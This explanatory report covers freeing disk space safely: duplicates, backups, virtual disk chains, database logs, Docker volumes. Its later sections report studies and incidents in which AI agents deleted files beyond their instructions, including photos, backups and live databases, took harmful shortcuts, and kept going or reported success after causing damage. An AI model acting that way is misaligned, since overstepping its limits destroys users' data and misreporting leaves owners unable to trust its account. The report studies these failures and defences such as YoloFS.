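Remaking a computed result takes its inputs, its program and computing time. In an invented example, a simulation runs for ten hours on a graphics processor rented at $2 an hour and leaves 40 GB of output. Running it again at that rate would cost $20. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a hard disk price of $20 per terabyte, at which 40 GB of disk costs 80 cents.

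Olken's comparison of the rent on disk space with the expected cost of a fetch also works here, with rerunning the job in place of the fetch. Storing the output costs 80 cents and rerunning the job costs $20, so keeping the output is cheaper if the chance of needing it is above 4%. If the same job had produced 2 TB, the disk space would cost $40, and rerunning the job would be cheaper even if the owner were certain to need the output once.

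The comparison leaves out the ten-hour wait, which matters if the owner needs the results for a presentation that day. It also depends on the job giving the same answer again, which may not happen if the program uses random numbers or someone has since updated it. Both points favour keeping the output, perhaps on an external drive.

Storing files that people keep using can cost far less than making them again. Zheng and colleagues replayed 2.07 billion requests to a platform for AI-generated images. Making the images again from their prompts cost over 100 times as much as storing them, even with the most popular ones kept in a cache. The cheapest option was to store a compact intermediate version, saved after most of the computation but before the final step. This cost about half as much as storing the finished images. The owner of a simulation might similarly keep the simulated data and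 delete the animations made from it, if the animations take only minutes to produce.

Long jobs also leave checkpoints, saved states that let them restart after a failure. *stdchk* (Al Kiswany, Ripeanu and colleagues, 2007) describes these as a low risk to lose. Programs often write a checkpoint once and read it only if something goes wrong, and a newer one may make it obsolete. If a running job has 20 checkpoints of 5 GB each, deleting the oldest 18 frees 90 GB and leaves two to fall back on. If all 20 are deleted, a crash could send the job back to the beginning. Some developers keep old checkpoints for finding bugs, so it is still worth asking them before deleting any.

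In science, the larger files are often the ones a computer can make again. *Preserving the value of large scale data analytics over time* (2016) notes that the intermediate data in an analysis often outgrow the inputs by orders of magnitude. According to *Overview of the distributed image processing infrastructure*, the Rubin Observatory's survey of the sky will record five petabytes of raw images a year, and every year the observatory will process all its raw images again, producing data that average 2.3 times the size of the input. With an enormous amount of computing, the observatory could remake this larger collection from the raw images, but it could not photograph a past year's sky again.

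### Finding a true duplicate

Whether recordings and original work can be safely deleted depends on whether there is another copy. ManKier's *fdupes*, the manual page for a program that finds duplicate files, describes a search that compares the files' sizes, then their MD5 hashes, and finally the files themselves, byte by byte. Comparing sizes is quick and rules out most pairs, because files of different lengths can't be identical. The byte-by-byte comparison confirms the match, since people can deliberately create two different files with the same MD5 hash.

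An agent that compares only names and sizes can delete work that has no other copy. Suppose the owner copied the virtual machine disk (A) to an external drive two years ago and kept using the original until 14 months ago. Both files have the same name and the same apparent size of 120 GB, because the apparent size of a simulated disk doesn't change as people work on it, but ten months of work exist only in A. If the agent compared the files' hashes, it would find that they differ and know that the external copy is out of date.

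Two files can have different hashes even if the owner wouldn't care about the difference. For example, a relative's compressed copy of a birthday video won't match the original's hash, but it shows the same birthday. The owner can decide whether the blurrier copy is good enough.

Computing hashes means reading every byte, so the earlier warnings about access dates and files stored in the cloud also apply. Deleting duplicates may also free less space than people hope. Of the 180 large files in *Saving Storage Space Using Files on the Web*, only six were duplicates within one person's list.

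### Deleting the duplicate twice

An agent that finds two identical files can safely delete one of them, but a second agent following the same rule may then delete the other. Suppose the owner has B in a Videos folder and on an external drive. On Monday, an agent deletes the copy on the drive because the same file is in Videos. On Tuesday, another agent, working from a list made the previous week, deletes the copy in Videos because the list still shows a copy on the drive, and the owner loses the video.

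According to ManKier, fdupes, a program that finds duplicate files, will list every file as its own duplicate if a user gives it the same folder twice. Someone who then deletes the "duplicate" loses the only copy. Fdupes can also be set to follow symbolic links, which are small files that point to another location. A user might then keep the link and delete the file it points to.

The same mistake is possible with files that aren't identical but can replace each other. An agent can delete either a zip file of photos or the unpacked folder, but deleting both could lose the photos. A simulation's output can be made again while its inputs exist, but an agent that has decided to delete the output might then conclude that nobody needs the inputs.

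Sometimes a processed file can be made from the raw data, but the raw data can't be recovered from the processed file. TERRA-REF's *Data Product Levels*, from a project that collects sensor data on crops, specifies whether the raw data can be recovered at each stage of processing. Level 0 is the raw data. Level 1a adds times and calibration details, and level 0 can be fully recovered from it. Level 1b converts the readings into other units, and the raw data can't be recovered from it. A researcher can therefore delete level 0 if they have level 1a, but not if they have only level 1b.

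An agent should first decide which files to keep, then delete only files that can be recovered from those or from a source outside the disk. It isn't enough for each file to have been recoverable when the agent started, because an earlier deletion may have removed what was needed to recover it. Just before deleting a duplicate, the agent should confirm that the copy it is relying on still exists, is a separate file and has the right hash.

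### Synchronised folders and old backups

If a synchronisation service put a file on a laptop, on a desktop computer and in the cloud, one deletion can remove all three copies. Ask Leo!'s *OneDrive Is Not Backup* begins with a complaint that combines several readers' experiences. Someone put files into OneDrive, waited for them to upload, deleted them from the computer, and found that the online copies had gone too. This happened because OneDrive keeps the folder the same everywhere.

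On personal accounts, a deleted file can usually be restored from the online recycle bin for 30 days, but when the bin is full, Microsoft deletes the oldest items early, sometimes after only three days. Deleting the largest files first can easily fill it. If the file was also on the computer, it goes to that computer's own recycle bin too, according to Microsoft's *Work with synced files in File Explorer*. It still takes up disk space there, so an agent trying to free space will probably try to empty that bin next.

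OneDrive copies on other computers have become less useful as a fallback. In *Files deleted from OneDrive cloud* (2026), the University of Waterloo announced that when someone deletes a file from the cloud, copies on their devices will no longer go to the local bin. People will have to restore the file from the bin on the web.

Microsoft says OneDrive may ask for confirmation when someone deletes lots of files at once. That could stop an agent clearing thousands of small files, but may not stop one deleting a single 48 GB video.

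A backup is different because it is meant to keep a file after the original has gone. It holds the file as it was on the day of the backup, though, so its value depends on what has happened since:

- The database (C) changed today. A backup from last night lacks today's records, and one from last month could be badly out of date.
- The virtual machine disk (A) hasn't changed for 14 months, if its date is right. A complete backup from six months ago should contain the current version.
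- The archive of an old laptop (D) may itself be the backup. If the laptop has gone, D is now the original.

Owners can also be wrong about what their backups contain. Many backup programs let people exclude large files or virtual machines to save space, and some eventually remove files that are no longer on the original disk. Even if the owner says the computer is backed up, the agent should find the particular file in the backup, restore it if there is room, and compare its hash with the original's.

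### How two experiments protect their data

Scientific projects have had to turn these ideas into rules that programs can follow unattended. The Cosmology Large Angular Scale Surveyor (CLASS) is a group of telescopes on a mountain in northern Chile. It records the sky in ten-minute chunks, which nobody can ever record again, and the computer on the mountain has to make room for new ones. Petroff, Appel and colleagues (2020), in *Control and systems software for the Cosmology Large Angular Scale Surveyor (CLASS)*, describe how it does this:

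1. A program on the mountain computes a hash for each file in a chunk and saves the hashes in a database.
2. Another program copies the chunk by radio link to a computer in the nearby town of San Pedro de Atacama.
3. The computer in the town computes the hashes again and compares them with the database.
4. If they match, it adds the chunk's new location to the database. If they don't, it treats the chunk as if it had never arrived.
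5. Once a day, if the mountain computer needs space, a program deletes the oldest chunks that have a verified copy in the town.

If this doesn't free enough space, the program reports an error and leaves the problem to a person. It never automatically deletes the only copy of a chunk. The program ignores size when choosing what to delete, and considers age only among chunks that are already safely stored elsewhere.

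The computer in the town follows the same rule, deleting a chunk only after a server in Baltimore has a verified copy. This prevents the accident with the family video. After the mountain computer deletes a chunk, the town may have the only copy for a while, and the rule protects it. Updating the database is the last step, so an interrupted transfer leaves the chunk listed as missing even if all of it arrived, and the likely mistake is keeping a file too long. The permanent copy is in Baltimore, with snapshots, nightly backups to a server in another location, and a cloud backup.

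ATLAS, another particle physics experiment at CERN, has data spread over more than 130 computing centres. It manages the data with a system called Rucio (Barisits, Beermann and colleagues, 2019, *Rucio*). A person or program that needs some data creates a replication rule, such as "keep two copies in the United States for 48 hours". Several people can have rules for the same copy, and Rucio can't delete it until all of those rules have ended.

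ATLAS uses rules to protect its primary data, the copies on disk that the experiment needs for its planned work. Secondary data are extra copies that speed up physicists' work, and Rucio deletes the least recently used of these when it needs space. When someone removes a rule, there is a 24-hour delay in case it was a mistake. Recordings from the detector itself are also protected by rules that never expire and are kept at storage sites where ATLAS has switched deletion off.

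The two systems differ over a last copy that nobody has asked to keep. If a physicist's 48-hour rule expires and no other rule covers the data, Rucio may delete every copy, whereas CLASS would keep the last one and report that the disk was full. Rucio's approach works because physicists know they have to ask for data to be kept. The owner of a personal disk has never created a rule for the family video and doesn't know they might need one, so an agent should follow CLASS and keep the only copy unless the owner decides otherwise. It could still use Rucio's 24-hour delay.

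## Who or what depends on the file?

The operating system may let an agent delete a file that the agent has no right to delete. It checks only whether the agent's account may make the change, not whether a colleague still needs the data or whether another file is useless without this one.

### The name on the file

An agent normally runs under its user's account, so it can delete almost anything the user can. On Linux, that can include files the user isn't allowed to open. Deleting a file removes its name from a folder, so Linux checks for write permission on the folder and usually ignores the permissions on the file itself. Shared temporary folders normally have stricter settings that stop ordinary users from deleting each other's files.

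Suppose every member of a research group can add and remove files in a shared data folder. One member asks an agent to free 50 GB, and the largest file is a colleague's 200 GB simulation output. The deletion would succeed without a warning, even though the member had no right to authorize it.

The file's recorded owner would have been a useful clue in that case, but the owner isn't always a person. On Linux, the database program PostgreSQL usually runs under its own account, "postgres", which owns the database files. Windows has similar service accounts. Microsoft's *Hyper-V snapshots, checkpoints, and differencing disks (AVHDX) troubleshooting guidance* explains how to give a virtual machine's own account full access to the folder that holds its files. These account names identify the program that needs the files, but not the customers or patients whose records are inside.

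Copying can also change the recorded owner. The recorded owner of the old laptop's archive (D) is probably whoever copied it to the disk, but the archive might contain a partner's tax records. The partner would then have an interest in D, but may not have an account on this computer.

### A virtual disk underneath another one

The virtual machine disk (A) hasn't changed for 14 months, but it could still be part of a virtual machine that somebody used this morning. QEMU, a program that runs virtual machines, can create a new disk image, called an overlay, on top of an existing one, called its backing file. The overlay records only the differences from the backing file. Libvirt, a toolkit for managing virtual machines, uses such overlays as snapshots. Its *Internals of incremental backup handling in qemu* explains that the virtual machine writes to the top image and reads anything missing there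 from the images below.

QEMU never modifies a backing file unless someone tells it to merge changes into that file. The base of a chain is therefore often a huge file with an old modified date, so both size-first ranking and the space-time product would put it near the top. If A is the base for a 3 GB overlay, deleting A leaves 3 GB of scattered changes that can't run as a virtual machine.

Moving A to an external drive can break the chain too, because an overlay often records the full path of its backing file. libvirt's *Disk image chains* gives a command to correct the path.

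The command `qemu-img info --backing-chain` lists a chain from the top image down to the base. If an agent runs it on A, it shows what A depends on but not what depends on A. To find the images that depend on A, the agent has to run the command on every other disk image it can find and look for A in the results.

QEMU has two tools for safely shortening a chain when the virtual machine is off:

- `qemu-img commit` merges the overlay's changes into its backing file. This would damage any other overlay that uses the same backing file.
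- `qemu-img rebase` can copy everything the overlay needs into the overlay, which then works on its own. In its safe mode, this works only while the old backing file still exists.

Neither option frees much space here. Merging the overlay into A saves at most about 3 GB, and making the overlay independent requires copying most of A's contents into it before anyone can delete A. Libvirt has its own commands for merging. According to a mailing-list reply from libvirt (2025), `virsh snapshot-delete` merges the overlay into the base by design. Deleting a snapshot therefore keeps the disk's current contents but removes the option of returning to that point.

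Hyper-V, Microsoft's software for running virtual machines, builds similar chains when someone saves a snapshot, which it calls a checkpoint. Microsoft's troubleshooting guidance lists manual deletion among the causes of broken chains. If a disk in the chain is missing, Microsoft advises restoring it from a backup or, if that isn't possible, creating a new virtual machine with whichever healthy disk remains.

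The `Get-VHD` command shows a disk's parent. The safe way to remove a checkpoint is through Hyper-V Manager or the `Remove-VMSnapshot` command. Microsoft's *Avoid using checkpoints on a virtual machine that runs a server workload* tells administrators to shut the machine down to complete the process. Merging ideally needs free space equal to the size of the disk, so someone who waits until the drive is full may have to attach another drive first.

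### Databases and their logs

PostgreSQL keeps a write-ahead log, which records every change to the data files. After a crash, PostgreSQL replays the log to make the data consistent again, according to its *Continuous Archiving and Point-in-Time Recovery (PITR)*. Another set of files records which transactions (groups of changes that succeed or fail together) succeeded.

Until 2017, the folders for these files were called `pg_xlog` and `pg_clog`. The blog post *Waiting for PostgreSQL 10* (2016) mentions "horror stories" of people who ran short of disk space, assumed that the folders held ordinary logs, and emptied them. PostgreSQL's *Release Notes* (2017) confirm that users had caused "irrecoverable data loss" this way. Version 10 renamed the folders `pg_wal` and `pg_xact`. Paquier, who made the change, wrote that it was meant to protect users tempted to delete everything with a name ending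 in "log".

PostgreSQL's *File System Level Backup* explains that table files are unusable without the transaction records in `pg_xact`. Those records use two bits per transaction, so 100 million transactions need only 25 MB. Someone could make a 35 GB database unusable by deleting a folder far too small to appear in a list of the largest files.

The safe way to remove data is through the database program, with a command such as `DROP TABLE`. PostgreSQL removes old write-ahead logs automatically. If they keep piling up, the usual cause is a failed archiving job or a second server that has stopped collecting changes, and an administrator should fix the cause instead of deleting the logs.

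Other databases have the same weakness. Microsoft's *The transaction log* warns SQL Server users never to delete or move the log unless they fully understand the consequences. If the database (C) is an SQLite file, it may have a companion with the same name plus `-journal` or `-wal`. SQLite needs this companion to repair the database after a crash. Deleting, moving or renaming the companion can leave the database corrupt, and so can moving the 35 GB file to another drive without it.

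### Photo libraries

Photo software often keeps its catalogue separate from the photos. In Adobe's Lightroom Classic, the catalogue records where each photo is and what edits the owner has made. According to Adobe's *Locate missing photos*, deleting or moving a photo in the Finder or File Explorer breaks the catalogue's link to it, and Lightroom marks the photo as missing. If the file has only moved, the owner can point Lightroom to the new location.

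The same icon appears when photos are on a disconnected external drive. An agent tidying the catalogue could therefore mistake all of that drive's entries for dead ones and remove them, along with the edits. Deleting the catalogue file itself would leave the photos intact but could lose years of editing.

Adobe's *Manage photos within folders* describes two ways to remove photos in Lightroom. "Remove" takes a photo out of the catalogue but leaves the file on the disk, so it frees almost no space. "Delete From Disk" also sends the file to the Trash or Recycle Bin, which the user then has to empty to free the space.

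Apple warns users not to alter the contents of a Photos library in the Finder, because they could accidentally delete or corrupt the library. Photos can leave imported files in their original locations, so the family video (B) might be part of the owner's photo library even if it looks like a stray file in a Videos folder. The owner should delete unwanted items from within Photos.

### Package stores that projects share

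Other projects may be using some of the package caches in F. For example, pnpm, a tool that installs JavaScript packages, keeps packages in a shared store and links projects to them. If someone deletes such a store by hand, projects with symbolic links break because the files they point to are gone. Projects with hard links keep working, but the deletion then frees little space.

Clearing the cache of Conda, a package manager popular with Python users, is "MOSTLY safe", according to ICER's *Cleaning out your Conda Cache on HPCC* (2022), written for users of Michigan State University's research computers. Conda uses hard links by default, but clearing the cache breaks any project set up with symbolic links.

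Conda's official cleaning command, `conda clean --packages`, can miss some dependencies. It removes "unused" packages, but conda's documentation warns that it doesn't check for packages installed through symbolic links. An agent should check conda's settings for symbolic links before running it.

The equivalent for pnpm is `pnpm store prune`, which removes packages that no project on the system uses. If a later installation needs one, pnpm downloads it again. The store's `projects` folder lists the projects that use the store, but it omits some types of installation. If pnpm can't read a link it needs to check, it stops pruning.

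### What "unused" means to Docker

Docker keeps long-lived data in volumes, storage areas that survive when someone deletes the container using them. Docker defines an unused volume as one that no container refers to, regardless of what it contains, so an unused volume may hold the only copy of a database.

Say a developer keeps an online shop's orders in a volume named "shop-data" and stops the shop's container over the holidays. The volume is still in use by Docker's definition, because a stopped container counts. Then an agent runs two cleanup commands:

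1. `docker system prune` deletes the stopped container but leaves the volume. No container now refers to "shop-data", so the volume has become unused.
2. `docker volume prune --all` deletes all unused volumes, and the orders are gone.

Both commands do exactly what the documentation describes. Docker never removes volumes automatically, because doing so "could destroy data", and its cleanup commands have fairly cautious defaults:

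| Command | What it deletes by default | What an extra option adds |
|---|---|---|
| `docker image prune` | Images with no tag and no container | `-a`: every image that no container uses |
| `docker container prune` | All stopped containers | – |
| `docker volume prune` | Unused anonymous volumes | `--all`: unused named volumes |
| `docker buildx prune` | Dangling build cache | `--all`: internal and frontend images |
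| `docker system prune` | Stopped containers, unused networks, dangling images and unused build cache | `-a`: all unused images; `--volumes`: unused anonymous volumes |

Each command asks for confirmation unless the user adds `--force`, which an agent working unattended may well do.

An anonymous volume is reasonable to delete first because nobody named it, but its contents may still matter. Docker's official PostgreSQL image creates one for the database if the user doesn't provide a volume, so even the default volume command can delete the only copy of the data.

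According to Docker's *volume prune*, the command deletes only unused anonymous volumes by default since version 1.42 of Docker's programming interface, whereas earlier versions also deleted unused named volumes. An agent can run `docker version` to check which version it has. Podman, an alternative to Docker, has the same default as the newer versions.

The operators of one test server cleared unused images but not volumes. Autonomic (2026), a technology cooperative, reports that the server's disk filled up and seven test runs in a row failed. The results showed only "failure", so the problem looked like faults in the software under test. Every run had downloaded images and nothing had removed the old ones, which had grown to 72 GB. Clearing the unused images freed 69.8 GB and took the disk from 73% full to 22%.

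Autonomic then changed its cleanup script to prune unused images whenever the disk is at least 60% full. The script doesn't touch volumes, because some hold data that the server keeps ready between runs. The note calls these volumes "legitimately dangling" because no container refers to them, by design. If the script removes the wrong image, the server can usually download it again, but it may have no other copy of the data in a volume.

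### Looking for dependants

An agent can look for several kinds of dependence before it deletes a file:

| Check | How | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Open files | `lsof`, or Resource Monitor on Windows | Programs that aren't running now |
| Configuration | Search settings, scheduled jobs and virtual machine definitions for the file's path | Paths that a program puts together as it runs |
| Links from other files | Check other disk images, catalogues and package stores | Files on other computers or disconnected drives |
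| Docker volumes | `docker ps -a --filter volume=` followed by the name | Data that someone is keeping without a container |
| Other accounts | Look at the owner and group, then ask those people | People who only read the file |

The agent also needs enough access for these checks to work. Without administrator rights, `lsof` may not show files that other people's programs have open, so an empty result on a shared machine is weak evidence that a file is not in use.

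Files that the agent created during the task are easier to judge. If it unpacked D into a temporary folder to look inside, it can delete the unpacked copy afterwards, provided nobody has added or changed anything there. It should record each file's path when it creates the file, because if it later identifies its files by date and owner, it may include files that the user's other programs wrote at the same time under the same account.

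No search can prove that nobody depends on a file. For example, an accountant's computer might read C over the network once a year, using settings stored only on that computer. For most of the year, every check in the table could find no sign of this.

A search that finds nothing still makes dependence less likely. Suppose there is a 20% chance that something depends on a file, and the agent's checks would find four out of five such dependants. If they find none, the remaining chance is

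(0.20 × 0.20) / (0.20 × 0.20 + 0.80) ≈ 5%.

The numbers are invented. A one in twenty chance of being wrong might be acceptable for an installer that anyone can download again, but it is far too high for a database with no other copy. Before deleting the database, the agent should ask the people who might use it, who may not include the person who asked for the cleanup.

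## What do AI agents do when asked to free space?

AI agents can free a lot of space, and in the best accounts they do it mostly by deleting caches and other things the owner can get back. But in tests that offered a risky shortcut, most models took it, and public reports describe agents deleting photos, backups and finished work. In some of the worst losses, the agent chose a sensible folder to delete but ran a command that deleted a different one, so the way it ranked files was not the cause.

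### Cleanups that went well

In January 2026, a developer with 7 GB free on a Mac's 494 GB disk asked Claude Code for help. This cleanup, mentioned near the start, began with a list of the 20 biggest folders. The developer used a mode in which Claude Code explores the disk, writes a plan, and waits for approval before deleting anything. By the end, 220 GB was free.

The biggest folders in the developer's home folder were Library (83 GB), the code folder (31 GB) and the photos (15 GB). The photos stayed, and so did 2.3 GB of old conversations with Claude that the developer wanted for reference. These were the largest deletions:

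| What the developer deleted | Space |
|---|---|
| Docker build cache | 51.2 GB |
| Docker volumes | 47.6 GB |
| Python environments (installed packages for each project) | 17 GB |
| Caches of package managers and other programs | 10 GB |
| Docker images | 8.8 GB |
| AI models the developer had stopped using | 7 GB |

So the size ranking showed where to look, but the developer mostly chose what to delete by asking whether a tool could rebuild it.

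The volumes were the exception, since an unused volume can hold the only copy of a database. The command in this cleanup included named volumes and skipped Docker's confirmation. The developer's blog post warns that the command deletes databases. It says the volumes were "probably" left over from containers stopped months earlier, but doesn't mention checking their contents. The volumes accounted for more than a fifth of the space freed, and they were deleted on a guess that may well have been right.

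The deletions in the post's summary add up to about 164 GB, but free space rose by 213 GB. The other 49 GB or so could be files that the summary leaves out or space that macOS released by itself. Docker's forecasts were unreliable. It listed 46 GB of images as reclaimable, but deleting the unused ones freed only 8.8 GB. Clearing the build cache freed 51.2 GB, against a forecast of 21 GB.

MacStories' *How I Freed Up 400 GB of Storage on My Mac* reports an even larger cleanup with Claude Code from the same month. The details are for paying members, and the public introduction gives only the total, not what Claude Code listed, what it deleted or what the owner checked first.

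An agent that frees a lot of space may do so partly through questionable deletions. On the MacRumors forum, jkfyoung0, a professional photographer, described 724 GB of hidden "system data" that several cleaning programs had failed to find. Claude Code traced nearly all of it to saved document revisions, mostly of photos, and talked the photographer through deleting them, which freed 561 GB. The post calls these revisions a cache, but a revision is an earlier version of a file, which may exist nowhere else. Perhaps the photographer would never have wanted any of them, but the post doesn't mention anyone checking the revisions first.

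People also make this kind of mistake. Someone who replied to the photographer described asking human administrators for more storage. The administrators made room by deleting a data repository, and six months of work was lost.

None of this gives a success rate. People tend to write about a cleanup soon afterwards, when the disk has lots of free space and they haven't yet needed any of the deleted files.

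Some users now give agents a ready-made procedure. *Disk Cleanup*, a set of instructions for Claude Code from an online registry, has the agent survey caches, Docker and other known places on a Mac, then show the user a table sorted by size. The user picks one of four levels of cleanup, from "safe" to choosing items individually. Sorting by size is much less dangerous here than on a whole disk, because programs can download again or rebuild most of the entries. The agent also moves files to the trash instead of deleting them permanently, so mistakes are easier to undo.

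### One project's files or everyone's

*SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 716 tasks in small software projects. Each model worked in an isolated container where it could run commands and change files. The researchers judged each model by what it did, including any damage to files and data, rather than by its final message.

One of the tasks is about freeing space. Several projects share a machine, and the user asks the agent to deal with old files from a project called web-preview. The user tells it to choose one of two cleanup methods, which the documentation on the machine describes:

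- **The careful method** takes several steps. The agent looks up the project, reads two notes about the quarantine area, and moves only web-preview's files there.
- **The quick method** needs only the project's name, but it deletes everything in the shared cache, including the files of two other projects.

Most models tended to choose the quick method. Of the two models for which Hu and colleagues give individual results, Claude Opus 4.6 used the careful method and DeepSeek-R1 used the quick one. A model could make this mistake because a tool that asks for a project name looks as if it will affect only that project.

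The other projects could probably rebuild their cached files, so the harm might be a few hours of slow work, but the user had no right to impose that on them. The careful method also has a drawback, because if the quarantine area is on the same disk, moving files there frees no space until somebody deletes them.

The free-space task is one of 186 in which the request is reasonable and there is no attacker, but the agent could choose a harmful way to carry it out. Across all 13 models, 68.3% of runs were harmful, excluding those in which the model failed to do the job or refused when a safe method was available. With those runs included, the figure is about 60%. The researchers attribute most of the harm to the model misunderstanding the task.

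Claude Opus 4.6 chose carefully in one task, but across the attacker-free tasks that involved a risk of destroying files, it caused harm in 51.5% of the runs that counted. That was the lowest rate of any model, and the highest was 77.4%.

Another group of tasks had warnings in places such as README files and code comments, and the harmful rate for those was 82.5%. These were different tasks, so the comparison doesn't prove that warnings make agents worse. But the high rate suggests that a written notice, such as Adobe's warning never to delete anything under one folder, may not be enough to stop an agent.

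These rates would be far too high as estimates for ordinary cleanups. The researchers designed every task around a possible harm and counted harmful recommendations as well as harmful actions. An AI judge also made about 30% of the verdicts of harm, although human auditors agreed with 97% of the sample they checked.

### When the user doesn't say which files

The instruction "Free up 50 GB" specifies an amount but no files. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured what agents do when an instruction is vague about its target. They wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each of 69 kinds of maintenance task, such as cleaning a build cache or deleting an expired file, for a total of 2,208 instructions.

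The versions differed in how clearly they stated the action, how exactly they identified the target, and whether a mistake would affect a contained system or a shared one. The files and the correct action stayed the same. Five combinations of model and agent program then carried out the instructions without asking permission for each step.

A program compared the files and services before and after each run. A run was a safe success only if the agent made the intended change and nothing else. The results depended heavily on whether the instruction identified the target:

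| | Exact target | Vaguest target |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acted, out of all runs | 70.9% | 59.5% |
| Safe success, out of runs where it acted | 67.9% | 8.6% |
| Wrong target, out of runs where it acted | 9.6% | 75.1% |
| Safe success, out of all runs | about 48% | about 5% |

The last row comes from multiplying the first two. With an exact target, for example, 70.9% × 67.9% is about 48%.

Agents were somewhat less likely to act when an instruction was vague, for example if it mentioned "the old one" when there were several. When they did act, they usually chose a plausible but wrong item.

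Higher stakes made almost no difference to how often agents acted or how often they succeeded safely. Agents acted in 65.5% of runs when the instruction described a contained system and 64.0% when it described a shared or live one. Of the runs where they acted, 42.4% and 43.0%, respectively, were safe successes.

According to the paper's abstract, the agent crossed at least one boundary in 55.8–67.8% of runs, meaning it changed the wrong thing or did more than it should have. That range covers only the runs in which the agent acted. Over all runs, the range was 27.0–46.3%, depending on model and program. DeepSeek-v4 acted in 83% of its runs and almost never asked a question, while Claude Haiku 4.5 acted in about half and asked much more often.

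Freeing space is a somewhat different problem, because each of these tasks had one correct target, while there may be many safe ways to free 50 GB. On the example disk, an agent could delete all of F, the model weights (E) and the installer (G), which total 54 GB, if the owner can download or rebuild them. Another limitation is that the models tested, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini, are small, and their makers have since released newer ones.

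*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 and GLM-5.3, on 48 practical computer tasks, with one part of each instruction made unclear or left out. When the goal was unclear or missing, the share of runs that finished the task fell by 57.2 percentage points. When a constraint was unclear or missing, such as a restriction on what the agent could use, that share fell by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that obeyed the constraints fell by 73 points.

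Some of that drop was unavoidable, because an agent can't be expected to follow a rule it has no way of knowing. But owners leave out rules in real cleanups too. If someone doesn't think to say "keep the family videos", an agent may delete them to free 50 GB and report that the job is done. Agents sometimes asked for clarification, but Huang and colleagues estimate that answers would mostly have helped the agents finish tasks and would have prevented few of the violations.

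### Losses that people reported

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 207 described actual harm or demonstrated an attack. Deletion accounted for 39% of the 207, overwriting or otherwise changing files for 44%, and leaking secrets for 17%.

Of the cases where the researchers could tell whether recovery was possible, 40% involved at least some permanent harm, 29% took substantial effort to recover from, and 31% were easy to recover from. These figures cover all kinds of harm, so the share of deletions that were permanent may differ.

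In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction is known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. An agent's report that a cleanup went well is therefore weak evidence that it did.

These numbers can't show how often agents cause harm, because nobody counted the sessions in which nothing went wrong. But the individual reports show what careless deletion can cost:

- **Computed results.** An agent deleted 11 hours of output from an AI model without permission, then restarted the job while the user slept. If the inputs survived, the loss was mostly time.
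- **Personal photos.** Another agent deleted photos outside its project over two days, despite written instructions to delete only within the project.
- **Files with no duplicate.** A user asked an agent to remove a folder only if it was empty. It wasn't, but the agent deleted it anyway, and the files inside were unique.
- **Copies with nothing in them.** An agent copied the empty placeholders that iCloud leaves for files stored online, then deleted the originals. The user lost 110 legal documents.
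- **A backup.** During a cleanup, an agent deleted a backup of a project's history. The owner could recover it only from a snapshot.

The agent could have saved the legal documents by checking the size of the copies, which was zero.

Two other reports describe the opposite problem, in which an agent program filled the disk with junk. In one, a program that collected an agent's output read its own file in a loop and wrote 696 GB in 23 minutes. In the other, an agent's task produced an 851 GB output file. On either disk, the largest file was probably the right one to delete, once the program writing it had stopped.

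### Path errors and ranking errors

Many of the best-known cases of agents wiping data were path errors, in which an agent deleted something it hadn't meant to delete. In a ranking error, the agent deletes the file it meant to, but that file was a bad choice. Better ranking can help with ranking errors, but not with commands that point to the wrong folder.

Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes an explanation of how Claude Code deleted most of the files on a user's Mac. The delete command listed three folders and then `~/`, shorthand for the user's whole home folder. Choosing those three folders may have been sensible.

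The collection by Zhong and colleagues includes several variations:

- An agent tried to delete a file whose name was just "~", and the system took that to mean the home folder.
- After a user interrupted a task, the agent program lost track of its current folder. A command meant to empty a build folder ran in the main project folder instead.
- A user asked an agent to clear a project's cache, and a mistake in handling quotation marks made the command wipe the whole D: drive.

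Clearing a project's cache is one of the safest choices an agent can make. A perfect estimate of every file's value wouldn't have prevented that loss.

Newer models have made the same kind of mistake. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on a handful of cases in which GPT-5.6 unexpectedly deleted files. Most often, the model was trying to point `$HOME`, the setting that holds the home folder's location, to a temporary folder and deleted the real home folder by mistake. This usually happened when the user had given the agent full access without a sandbox to limit the files it could reach.

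In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, a user describes asking Codex, the company's programming agent, to delete unnecessary files from a project. The user reports losing 700 GB from the C: drive and noticing only when error messages about protected files appeared. The cause is unclear, but Codex may have used the wrong path or misidentified the files the user meant.

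An agent can also confuse an original with a copy. The engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to update a website when, because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the agent deleted the live system instead of only the duplicates (Fortune, 2026). It also deleted the system's database, which held years of course data that Grigorev eventually recovered with help from AWS support. Ji and colleagues describe a similar incident at the company PocketOS, where an agent reportedly working on a test system deleted the live database and its backups.

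Path errors do give size-first ranking one small advantage, because it needs fewer deletions. Suppose each delete command has an independent one in a thousand chance of pointing to the wrong place. With one command, the risk is 0.1%. With 50 commands, it is

1 − 0.999^50 ≈ 4.9%.

The numbers are invented. Clearing caches needn't take many commands, since one command can delete a cache folder with 90,000 files in it. An agent can reduce the risk much more directly by listing the full path of everything a command will delete before running it.

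The studies in this section show that agents sometimes delete valuable files, but none shows whether listing the largest files first makes that more likely. In the free-space task from Hu and colleagues, the agent chooses between two ready-made methods and doesn't have to rank files. Each task from Ji and colleagues has one correct target. Zhong and colleagues divide wrong actions into wrong goals, wrong scope and incorrect use of tools, but don't record whether the agent had sorted the files by size.

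### Making deletions reversible

Zhong and colleagues also built YoloFS, a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. It works like this:

1. When the agent deletes a file, the file disappears from the agent's view but stays on the real disk.
2. After each command, the agent sees a list of the files that the command created, changed or deleted.
3. If something looks wrong, the agent can go back to an earlier state.
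4. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and decides whether to make them permanent. The agent can't do this itself.

YoloFS also asks the user before letting the agent read certain files, since nobody can undo the reading of a password.

The team tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage. In one, a cleanup script also deleted the project's README and backup files. Claude Code on its own failed to prevent the damage in 10 of the 11 tasks. With YoloFS, it noticed and undid the damage in eight, including the cleanup task.

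In the other three, Claude Code saw the changes but accepted them. One script copied a project's source code to another folder and then deleted the original, and the agent assumed this was a normal part of the job. The real files were still there, so the user could reject the changes.

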